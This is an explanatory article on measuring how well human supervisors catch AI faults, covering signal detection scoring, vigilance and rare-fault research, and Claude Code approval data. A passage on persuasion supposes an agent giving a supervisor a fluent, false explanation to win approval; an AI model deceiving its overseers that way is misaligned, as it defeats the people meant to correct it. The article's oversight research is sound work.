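# Testing the Human Supervisors of AI Systems

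## What it means to test the human supervisor

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch, review or approve what an AI system does, and to step in when it goes wrong. Organisations rely on it for systems that rank job applicants, score credit or read medical scans, and for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little direction. The person who does this work is a supervisor, or a reviewer if they check finished work. Evaluations usually measure the AI and assume the supervisor can do the job. Testing the supervisor means measuring how often a person in that role catches a fault.

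Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent's original default settings made it ask for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). During a long job, a developer might click yes on the fortieth request, which is to delete a folder. The log would record the approval, but nobody could tell from it whether the developer had read the request.

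Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. That reading is plausible, though Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check to replace the prompts. The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts, because if nearly all the commands are harmless, a developer who reads every one with care will approve nearly all of them too. A better test is to insert a request that a careful reader would refuse and count the refusals. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

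### Forms of supervision

Supervision differs according to when the person comes in. In live monitoring, the system acts by itself while someone watches, ready to take over, as an operator does in a chemical plant. The person watching has to notice an event that nobody announces. In approval, the system can't act until someone agrees, and that person faces the same small question over and over. In review afterwards, someone decides whether completed work stands, as when a developer reads an agent's code before it joins the product or an auditor goes through a sample of last month's decisions. The reviewer may have more time, but has to find the flaw in something that looks finished.

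*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which assigned people monitor a system and intervene in it to reduce risk, and it measures effectiveness by how far harm becomes less likely or less severe. It also divides oversight by scale into three layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient works in the real-time layer. A developer who watches thousands of cases for a slow decline in accuracy, and retrains the model, works in the systemic layer. A hospital officer who orders retraining because of patient reports works in the compliance layer, which covers people who enforce rules and contracts. The layers matter to a tester because some faults show up only across many cases. A system that treats one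 group of patients slightly worse than another may never produce a report that looks wrong, so it would make little sense to mark the radiologist down for missing the fault.

The supervisor of an AI agent is often just its user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user is trying to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them.

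### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor can succeed only if there is a detectable fault, the supervisor is able to see it, and the supervisor has the authority and means to act. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest philosophical account of this, in which a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option" and confers none.
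- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the risk, and about which action would avert it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal mind would wander, the condition fails, however skilled the watcher.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour.

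On this account, supervisors who have causal power, epistemic access and self-control are morally responsible, so an organisation that denies them any of the three can't fairly blame them for problems that get through. How much of each is enough depends on the job, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave that open.

Gaube and colleagues come closer to something a tester could use. In their framework, monitoring depends on whether the right information is available and whether the supervisor detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention depends on whether the supervisor is able to act and whether a workable action exists at that moment. A failure at any of these points can cause a miss. If the log never showed the fault, for example, the log's designer is responsible.

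*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the visibility of an error affects whether people catch it. In its experiment, 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an on-screen check, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants readily spotted the on-screen failures. They resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with agents that operate a computer. Participants had a full record of the agent's steps to read but still missed small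 errors with large consequences.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The suspicion that people supervise automated systems badly is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate and the job of monitoring the automation.

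People are poor at watching for rare events. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Operators also won't keep checking a system that has run acceptably for a long time. Their skills fade too, so the person who has to take over in an emergency may be out of practice. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, might require the most spending on operator training.

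A deeper difficulty, which applies with some force to AI, is that the plant installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does. If it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to judge the results. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task".

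Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reported that technology had become faster and more reliable but the same ironies remained. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and also claim that long use of such systems erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence is preliminary.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) starts from Bainbridge's point that advanced systems depend on the people around them. It objects to treating variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate, and argues that few of the usual remedies would work without that variation. This is a fair warning to anyone who builds a test, because part of a good operator's value lies in coping with trouble that nobody foresaw. A planted fault, meaning a known error put in front of a supervisor to see whether the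 supervisor notices, can only represent trouble the tester thought of.

### The proposal

Bainbridge gave reasons to expect human supervisors to fail but did not say how often they would. The proposal for measuring this is to evaluate the person as well as the model, under working conditions, and report an error rate for both. The model's error rate is how often it produces a fault. The supervisor needs a hit rate (the share of faults caught) and a false-alarm rate (the share of sound items wrongly flagged). Both are necessary because a supervisor who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate but be useless.

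Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1% of its tasks, and its supervisor catches 39% of those errors, roughly the share of silent defects that participants resolved in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The supervisor would then miss about six errors in every thousand tasks. Evaluators who test only the model and assume that the supervisor is competent would put that number near zero.

Many rules assume that people can supervise algorithms reliably. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that the vast majority of research finds they cannot, and that policies based on this assumption create a false sense of security. Sterz and colleagues consider the literature more mixed, since there are documented cases of operators catching a machine's mistakes. Both can be right, because reliability varies with the job. Measuring how often supervisors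 catch mistakes in a particular job is therefore more useful than a general verdict on human oversight.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a short paper by Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), comes closest to working out the proposal in detail. It was prompted by the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. They compare two ways to check for it. An auditor with a checklist confirms that the supervisor has had training and that a stop button exists. An empirical test has supervisors monitor the system for a set period and records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that empirical tests require people who know how to run experiments, that the results may not carry over to another workplace, and that it isn't clear how often to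 repeat the tests, such as after every model update or change of staff. Where people disagree about the right answer, as they do about fairness, there may be no agreed standard for scoring supervisors. They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by using empirical tests when a checklist gives no clear result.

Some regulators have begun to recommend parts of this testing. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a voluntary self-assessment that the EU's data protection authority wrote for the Union's own institutions. It includes regularly injecting simulated anomalies while recording each operator's accuracy and speed, and periodically testing how operators decide without the machine. In Britain, the data protection regulator's guidance, ICO's *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option.

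Simpler alternatives to planting faults do not look promising. Asking supervisors how they did can miss failures. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had failed to fix the silent defect. Logging activity could also mislead, since people spent a larger share of the time not typing in the tasks where they resolved the defect, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing gave no reliable marker.

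The hard part is testing supervisors under working conditions. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* wore smart glasses in a laboratory, and we can't tell from a laboratory study whether people would do better or worse at a desk on an ordinary workday.

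### Three ways to miss a fault

The developer who approved the deletion may have gone wrong in any of three ways, and the log would look the same.

A lapse of attention is a failure to notice visible evidence. Bainbridge gives the example of managers who try to keep an operator alert by requiring a written log of instrument readings. This doesn't work, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, the developer may have looked at the word "delete" without noticing it.

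Over-reliance means trusting a machine more than its performance justifies. It includes automation complacency, which is checking a system less often than its reliability warrants, and automation bias, which is following its wrong advice or missing a problem because it gave no warning. The developer could have read the prompt properly but had stopped bothering after 39 harmless ones. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) describes a possible case from software projects. Among people who reviewed code from more than one AI agent, approval rates rose over time by about nine or ten percentage points, with similar rises for three different agents. This hints that the reviewers changed, since improvement in a single agent would not explain it. But the sample was small, and all three agents may have been getting better, in which case some relaxation was reasonable. Nobody can identify complacency without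 knowing how many faults there were to find.

A supervisor who checks an AI system's work, and may even doubt it, can still be persuaded by the system to accept it. For example, a developer might ask why a folder had to be deleted and get a fluent, false explanation from the agent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how to separate persuasion from trust in a good record. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that had been instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Depending on the participant, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and participants received outside feedback on the correct answers. The experiment then measured how participants responded to the model in the fifth conversation. If someone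 still moved towards the model's answer after it had been wrong all four times, a good record could not be the reason.

A tester can tell the failures apart by changing one thing at a time. If the supervisor catches a fault at the start of a shift but misses the same fault three hours in, the likely cause is lapsed attention. If the supervisor catches it only when the machine's recommendation is hidden, the cause is probably over-reliance. To detect persuasion, the tester needs to record the supervisor's judgement both before and after the supervisor sees the machine's argument. These failures will often occur together, and a tired reviewer who trusts the agent is presumably easier to persuade.

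### Person, role or arrangement

A result also depends on what the tester set out to measure. Testing whether a particular person should hold a post takes many items. Each participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues met only two silent defects, and 16 of the 36 caught one and missed the other, which provides almost no information about any of those 16.

A test of a role measures how well suitable people do the job as designed, with its usual hours, tools and workload. Pooled results can show this. In the same study, people who rated themselves beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, while self-rated advanced programmers resolved 57%, so an employer could change the rate by hiring different people. Other weaknesses come from the role itself and remain when the staff change. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also guard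 against unfairness in the system that ranks them, a conflict that anyone in that post would face.

The whole arrangement includes the model, the screen, the supervisor, any second reviewer and the route for raising an alarm, and it should be judged by how many faults reach the outside world. An automatic check that makes silent defects visible can lower that number without making anyone better at the job. The number can also rise while the supervisor is as good as before, because a new version of the model makes new kinds of mistakes. A hit rate means little without a description of the faults, since rates vary widely even within one small study, where participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in one programming task and 8% in another.

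## Scoring how well a supervisor detects faults

A hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a supervisor who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Overall accuracy can't replace these two rates. If 1% of an agent's actions contain a fault, a supervisor who approves everything is right 99% of the time. A useful score has to treat faulty and sound items separately. The supervisor can flag or approve either kind, which gives four possible outcomes.

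| | Supervisor flags it | Supervisor passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty item | Hit | Miss |
| Sound item | False alarm | Correct pass |

The hit rate comes from the top row and the false-alarm rate from the bottom row. Subtracting each from 100% gives the rates of misses and correct passes, so these two rates describe the whole table.

A test needs sound items as well as planted faults, and ideally the two should be alike in every other way. Rusconi, Ferri and colleagues (2015) used such a set in *XRIndex* when looking for people with an aptitude for baggage screening. They chose 15 pairs of X-ray images, each pair showing the same bag with and without a threat, and mirrored them to make 30 pairs. Someone who flags a bag merely because it is cluttered will flag both images in the pair, producing a false alarm for every hit.

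### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people can distinguish two kinds of item and how ready they are to say yes. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone, and later applied it to medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

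Suppose each item leaves the supervisor with some amount of suspicion. Faulty items arouse more of it on average, but some sound code looks odd and some faulty code looks tidy, so the two sets form overlapping bell curves on a graph. The supervisor flags anything above a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. The supervisor can catch more faults with fewer false alarms only if the curves move further apart or become narrower.

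Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations (a unit of spread). Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but we can calculate this distance from the hit rate and false-alarm rate. The calculation uses z, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(84%) is about 1 because about 84% of the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre. Similarly, z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. Most spreadsheets have a function for this conversion.

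Take a supervisor who catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound items. Since only 10% of sound items exceed the criterion, it must lie 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of their curve. Since 80% of faulty items exceed it, it must lie 0.84 below the centre of theirs. The centres are therefore 2.12 apart. The general formula is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The number c gives the position of the criterion, counted from the midpoint between the two centres:

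c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here c is −½ (0.84 − 1.28), or 0.22. A positive c means that the supervisor leans towards passing items, and a negative c means that they lean towards flagging them. A d′ of 0 means that the supervisor can't tell faulty items from sound ones. A supervisor with a d′ of 2.12 who saw one faulty and one sound item side by side would pick the faulty one about 93% of the time.

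The table compares this supervisor, Ana, with two other invented supervisors, Ben and Carla. Its last two columns assume that each reviews 1,000 items, 10 of them faulty.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Faults caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 8 | 99 |
| Ben | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 | 6 | 30 |
| Carla | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 6 | 99 |

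Ben and Carla have the same hit rate but different problems. Ben sees faults as well as Ana does but wants more evidence before he flags one, so training him to spot faults wouldn't help. His manager should find out whether he gets blamed for holding up work or believes that faults are rarer than they are. (People flag less when faults are rare.) Carla has trouble seeing the faults, so she may need training, more time or a clearer display. If her manager just told her to flag more, she could reach Ana's hit rate only by wrongly flagging about 24% of sound items.

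Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change of criterion, which calls for different remedies from a loss of sensitivity. They also report that doctors sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they had different criteria. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low criterion and look again at the positive ones with a high criterion. A team that reviews an agent's code could use the same two passes.

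Signal detection theory can't determine which criterion is right, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ana catches two more faults than Ben per thousand items but raises 69 more false alarms, or roughly 35 for each extra fault. That is worthwhile if the fault would wipe a customer database, but not if it is a misspelt comment. The EU's AI Act may give more weight to missed faults than to false alarms, since it mentions the danger of over-relying on a system but not the danger of wrongly overruling it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that this could reflect a choice to protect human autonomy even if that allows some human error, which in effect favours a low criterion. They note that unnecessary overruling also harms people, including those whose correct decisions get reversed.

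Data from Claude Code's approval prompts allow a rough estimate of d′ and c. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and ordinary users reject about 3% of prompts. If nearly all the prompts that users reject are harmless and the two groups behave alike, d′ is about 0.8 and c about 1.5. These are big assumptions, since the groups saw different prompts. But if the estimates are even roughly right, urging people to refuse more often would not solve the problem. At the same d′ with a neutral criterion, users would stop about 65% of dangerous commands but also refuse about 35% of harmless ones, which would make the agent unbearable to use.

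### Where the formulas can mislead

The formulas assume that both curves are normal (the standard bell shape) and have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal spread as the more doubtful assumption. It seems especially doubtful for supervision, where faults range from glaring to almost invisible. If the spreads differ, d′ changes when the criterion moves, even though the supervisor's ability to tell faults from non-faults stays the same. Testers can't detect this from yes-or-no answers, but they can if supervisors rate their suspicion on a scale, say from one to six. Each point on the scale serves as a separate criterion with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, and a curve through these pairs gives a measure of sensitivity that doesn't assume equal spreads.

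Perfect scores cause a more practical problem, because z(100%) is infinite. A common fix is to count a perfect score as if the supervisor had missed half an item. Ten hits out of ten then become 95%, and a hundred out of a hundred become 99.5%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, d′ is 2.9 in the first case and 3.9 in the second. Both supervisors caught every fault, so the difference comes entirely from the number of faulty items in each test.

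The theory also assumes that the supervisor looks at every item. Suppose someone approves half the items unread and judges the rest exactly as Ana would. Their hit rate would be 40% and their false-alarm rate 5%, which gives a d′ of 1.4 and a c of 0.95. These scores differ from Ana's only because half the items went unread, but a tester might conclude that this person detects faults poorly and is reluctant to flag them. Any test of approval prompts should therefore record, where it can, whether the person opened each item.

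### How many planted faults a claim needs

If a supervisor catches all of 59 planted faults, a company can claim with 95% confidence that the supervisor catches at least 95% of faults. A supervisor with a true hit rate of exactly 95% would have a 0.95^n chance of catching n faults in a row, which is just above 5% for 58 faults and just below it for 59. With a lower hit rate, the chance of catching all 59 would be smaller still. Claiming a hit rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 faults with no misses. As a rule of thumb, after n catches and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3/n.

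A single miss raises the number of faults the test needs from 59 to 93 for the 95% claim, and from 299 to 473 for the 99% claim. Even a supervisor who catches 98% of faults has only about a 30% chance of catching all 59, so a company that allows no misses will fail most supervisors of that standard.

Few supervisors will ever meet this many faults. If 1% of items are faulty and a reviewer handles 40 a day, 59 real faults take about 150 working days to arrive, and 299 take about three years. Someone else would also have to check the work to identify them. Planting faults makes the test faster, but planting too many makes the job unlike the one being tested. The planted faults also have to differ from one another, because a supervisor may remember a repeated one. Even the purpose-built X-ray set from Rusconi and colleagues had only 30 images with a threat, and half of those were mirror images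 of the others. If a test lasts months, the company may well replace the model before it ends, and the old faults may then no longer be typical.

Pooling results across reviewers gives a larger sample. Ten reviewers who face six faults each provide 60 results, which may be enough to support a claim about how well people in that role detect faults. But an average detection rate of 95% could come from nine reviewers who catch every fault and one who catches half.

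Smaller tests are still useful for finding large weaknesses, as long as the tester reports the uncertainty. If Ana's results came from 20 planted faults and 100 sound items, her d′ of 2.12 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.8, which includes Carla's score.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

All of this assumes that the tester knows which items are faulty. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and apply it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They argue that effective oversight depends on people detecting errors reliably, and that features of the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity, criterion or both. For example, an explanation next to each output might help supervisors see errors, or might only make them less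 inclined to flag anything. Inaccuracy is easy to score when there is a clear fact to check, such as whether a patient has a tumour, but scoring the detection of unfairness requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first.

Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from that paper to show how much depends on the choice. The provider of a hiring system states that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the most successful group's rate. The system then invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the outcome is unfair by the provider's standard. The employer may judge the process fair from the same figures, and one more invitation to a woman would have closed the gap. EU anti-discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the supervisor should look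 to the law rather than the provider's ratio. The ratio is also contentious. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls it a crude test that isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

The choice of standard can change a supervisor's score a great deal. Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 hiring rounds and flags 12 of them. By one standard, 20 rounds were unfair, and the supervisor flagged 10 of those and 2 of the 80 fair ones, which gives a d′ of 1.96. By another standard, only 10 were unfair, and the supervisor flagged 4 of those and 8 of the 90 fair ones, so the same flags give a d′ of 1.09. The tester can't avoid this choice by adopting every definition of fairness, because, as Langer, Lazar and Baum point out, no system can satisfy all of them at once. The problem is worse for AI systems that assist courts, because the only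 way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure, as Laux and Ruschemeier observe.

A tester can get round this by giving people a standard and measuring how well they apply it. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, a series of experiments on pay rises. Participants first learned from examples which employees deserved a rise, continuing until they had predicted 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions correctly. The hidden rule was that the average of three performance scores had to exceed 3.5. Participants then reviewed 256 decisions by a panel of managers, each shown with the employee's name and portrait, and flagged any that might be biased. In the first experiment, 64 decisions broke the rule, always by denying a rise to a woman who deserved one or granting a rise to a man who didn't.

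Participants flagged denied rises more readily than granted ones, mostly because they were quicker to suspect a refusal, whether or not it was fair. The harm done by a decision had a large effect on the criterion and only a small one on sensitivity. Hit rates alone could have given the false impression that people are much better at noticing unfair refusals than unfair favours. Jakob and colleagues conclude that training people to recognise discrimination suits a problem of sensitivity, while a problem of criterion may call for correcting their beliefs about how common discrimination is.

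This is good evidence that the method can work for fairness, but the experiment had a rule that everyone could learn, and real employers seldom have one. The researchers also excluded two of the 250 participants because their near-chance scores suggested they hadn't worked properly on the task. That makes sense in a study of how people perceive discrimination, but a test of supervisors would have to include such participants, because it is partly meant to identify people who don't engage with the task.

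Where no standard exists, a tester can still check for consistency. For example, a reviewer could see the same rejected application twice, some weeks apart, with only the applicant's gender changed. If the reviewer flags one rejection and passes the other, at least one judgement is hard to defend. Consistency is a weak test, though, because a reviewer who passes everything will do very well on it.

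### Speed and intervention

Spotting a fault helps only if the supervisor catches it in time and acts on it. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task but keep intervention separate, since a supervisor who identifies a problem may still be unable or unwilling to act. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on the seminar behind that framework, lists several possible measures of oversight, including whether people override wrong outputs, whether they follow the protocol and how the system performs in the long run.

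Time to detect matters most in live monitoring, where an alarm raised after the damage is too late to prevent it. Average detection time can mislead because it leaves out faults that nobody notices. Suppose one operator catches five easy faults in ten seconds each and misses five hard ones. Another catches the easy ones just as fast and takes a minute over each of the hard ones. The better operator has an average of 35 seconds and the worse one an average of 10. It is safer to report the share of faults caught before a deadline, with the deadline set by how long the fault takes to do harm. Review times can also help expose inattention, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine time stamps for this purpose. Approving a long document in two seconds suggests inattention, but taking ten minutes doesn't prove attention, because the reviewer may have spent that time away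 from the desk.

Recording whether the supervisor intervened brings the test closer to what the organisation cares about, but a single figure doesn't show where the failures occurred. If a supervisor notices 80% of faults, acts on 75% of those and chooses an action that works 90% of the time, the system stops 54% of faults. Better detection training could raise that to 67.5% at most. The remaining losses come from hesitation and from actions that don't work, and a tester can find them only by recording each step. Needless interventions also have to count against the supervisor, for the same reason that false alarms do.

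Checking whether a supervisor followed the protocol is easy, but a supervisor can complete every step of a bad protocol and catch no faults. Long-term outcomes, such as the number of patients harmed, come closest to measuring whether oversight achieves its purpose, but they take a long time to observe, and they change whenever the model does.

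## Attention over a long watch and when faults are rare

A supervisor's hit rate tends to fall as a monitoring session goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It also falls when faults are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. The two are easy to confuse because long, dull jobs usually involve both, but either can occur without the other. When only one code change in a thousand has a fault, a developer may miss it even when fresh. A radar operator may miss more signals in the second hour than in the first, even if they arrive at a steady rate. A rest might help the operator, but there is no obvious reason why it would help the developer.

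### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more and more signals as a watch went on, according to the National Academies' research review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

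Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the simple substitute that Mackworth built for the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step every second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, of which there were 12 in 20 minutes, or one in every hundred movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

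Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered completely. Another group had to listen for a telephone while they watched, which lowered their performance overall. When the phone rang after an hour, with a message urging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Mackworth told a further group to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft would enter a danger zone, but this made no difference. Many later experiments found the same early fall. The National Academies report that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

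Watching a pointer takes very little thought. Thackray and Touchstone, of the US Federal Aviation Administration, built a task closer to supervising an automated system. Participants watched a simulated radar screen for two hours while aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a label showing its altitude and speed. Sometimes three Xs replaced an altitude, which was easy to see. At other times two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which participants could discover only by comparing labels. Each event stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds.

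In the version in *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1988), 48 students watched 16 aircraft at a time. They missed none of the Xs, but they missed 4% of the matching altitudes in the first hour and 13% in the second. The average time to notice a match rose from about 20 seconds in the first half-hour to 29 in the last. Once they had noticed an event, they dealt with it as quickly and correctly at the end as at the beginning.

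The researchers also filmed the students' faces. The recordings were good enough to analyse 40 of the missed events, and in 39 of those the student's eyes were open and scanning the screen. A camera system that checked whether supervisors were looking at the display would have caught only one of these 40 lapses.

### Exhaustion or boredom

One explanation of the decrement is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. If so, a heavier workload should make detection fall faster, and rest should restore it. The other explanation is that so little happens that the person loses interest and their mind wanders. In that case, some extra work should help, and an interruption should restore performance even if it provides no rest.

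Mackworth's half-hour break doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that breaks work. The telephone message is more informative because it gave people no rest and they still improved at once, which is hard to explain if their attention had run out. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes another experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Half a minute seems a short time to recover from exhaustion, although it may be enough if people never get very tired.

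Air traffic experiments give more support to exhaustion. In *The Effect of Visual Taskload on Critical Flicker Frequency (CFF) Change* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1985), 20 students watched eight aircraft and another 20 watched 16. Each hour, there were 12 events in which two aircraft were at the same altitude. Only one student in the first group missed an event, and only once. In the second group, 15 students missed at least one, and the average rose from 0.6 misses in the first hour to 1.6 in the second. The researchers also measured how fast a light had to flash before it looked steady, a threshold that tends to drop when people are tired. It dropped only in the group with 16 aircraft.

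This evidence is weaker than it looks. The size of the drop in a student's flicker threshold did not reliably predict how many more events that student missed, and both groups reported becoming equally sleepy. The 90-second limit may also have exaggerated the difference between the groups. Average detection times lengthened in both, but students with eight aircraft were so much quicker that they could slow down considerably and still respond within the limit. Thackray and Touchstone checked each student's slowest detections and found no significant increase in the lighter task, though the average rose from 14 seconds to 22.

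Other experiments point towards boredom. In a 1961 study that Thackray and Touchstone discuss, half the participants only had to report a change on a surveillance display, while the others also had to classify it. Over three hours, detection declined only among those with the simpler job. Research on complex tasks is contradictory, however. The National Academies cite one experiment in which people who monitored three displays got worse from the first signal, and others in which people monitored up to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. There is also some evidence that a little extra mental work improves performance but that adding more makes it worse.

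Both explanations may therefore be right, at different levels of workload. Someone who supervises 30 busy AI agents may need fewer agents, while someone who watches a single agent that hardly ever stops may need more to do. A tester can find out which applies by varying the workload and checking whether detection late in the watch improves.

Researchers also disagree about what changes in the watcher's judgement. Klein and Feltmate recount that two teams applied signal detection theory to the question in 1963. One concluded that people demand more evidence as time passes, and the other that they become worse at telling signals from everything else. A third possibility is that people stop paying attention for short periods, which would distort d′ and c just as approving items unread does. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that one recent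 analysis designed to separate the three effects found all of them, but later analyses using the same approach found consistent support only for the demand for more evidence and the lapses in attention. If that is right, teaching supervisors to recognise faults will do little to stop the decline.

### When faults are rare

Most laboratory studies of visual search put a target in half or all of the displays, but radiologists and baggage screeners encounter targets far less often. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research. Wolfe's group later found the same effect in officers of the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports. Other researchers have found it in trained radiologists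 and in drivers watching for road hazards.

In an older experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to say whether one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. As it increased, people caught more of the larger discs but also raised more false alarms.

Researchers have proposed three ways that rarity causes misses. People may give up sooner, inspecting less of the image before deciding it is clear. They may want more evidence before calling something a target. Or their eyes may go less readily to the features that targets have, such as the dark blue that marks dense metal on an X-ray screen. A reviewer of an agent's code could fail in the same three ways, by skimming the last files, dismissing an odd line as probably fine, or no longer looking first at the commands that delete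 things.

Eye tracking can separate some of these causes. In one of the experiments by Becker and colleagues, 32 students searched displays of 24 shapes for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the displays. The students missed 32% of the targets. In a little over half of the misses they never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked at it without recognising it. When the researchers made targets more common, the students inspected no more shapes before giving up, but they looked sooner at shapes that resembled the most common target. This suggests that rarity causes misses mainly by changing where people look first. In two of the group's other experiments, though, people spent longer on displays without a target when targets were more common, as they would if rarity made them give up early.

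Security screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image, according to Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also report that people who look for two differently coloured targets at once guide their eyes less well and waste time on objects that match neither. Reviewers of AI output usually have to look for far more than two kinds of fault, so they may well have the same problem, although reading text may not work just like searching a picture.

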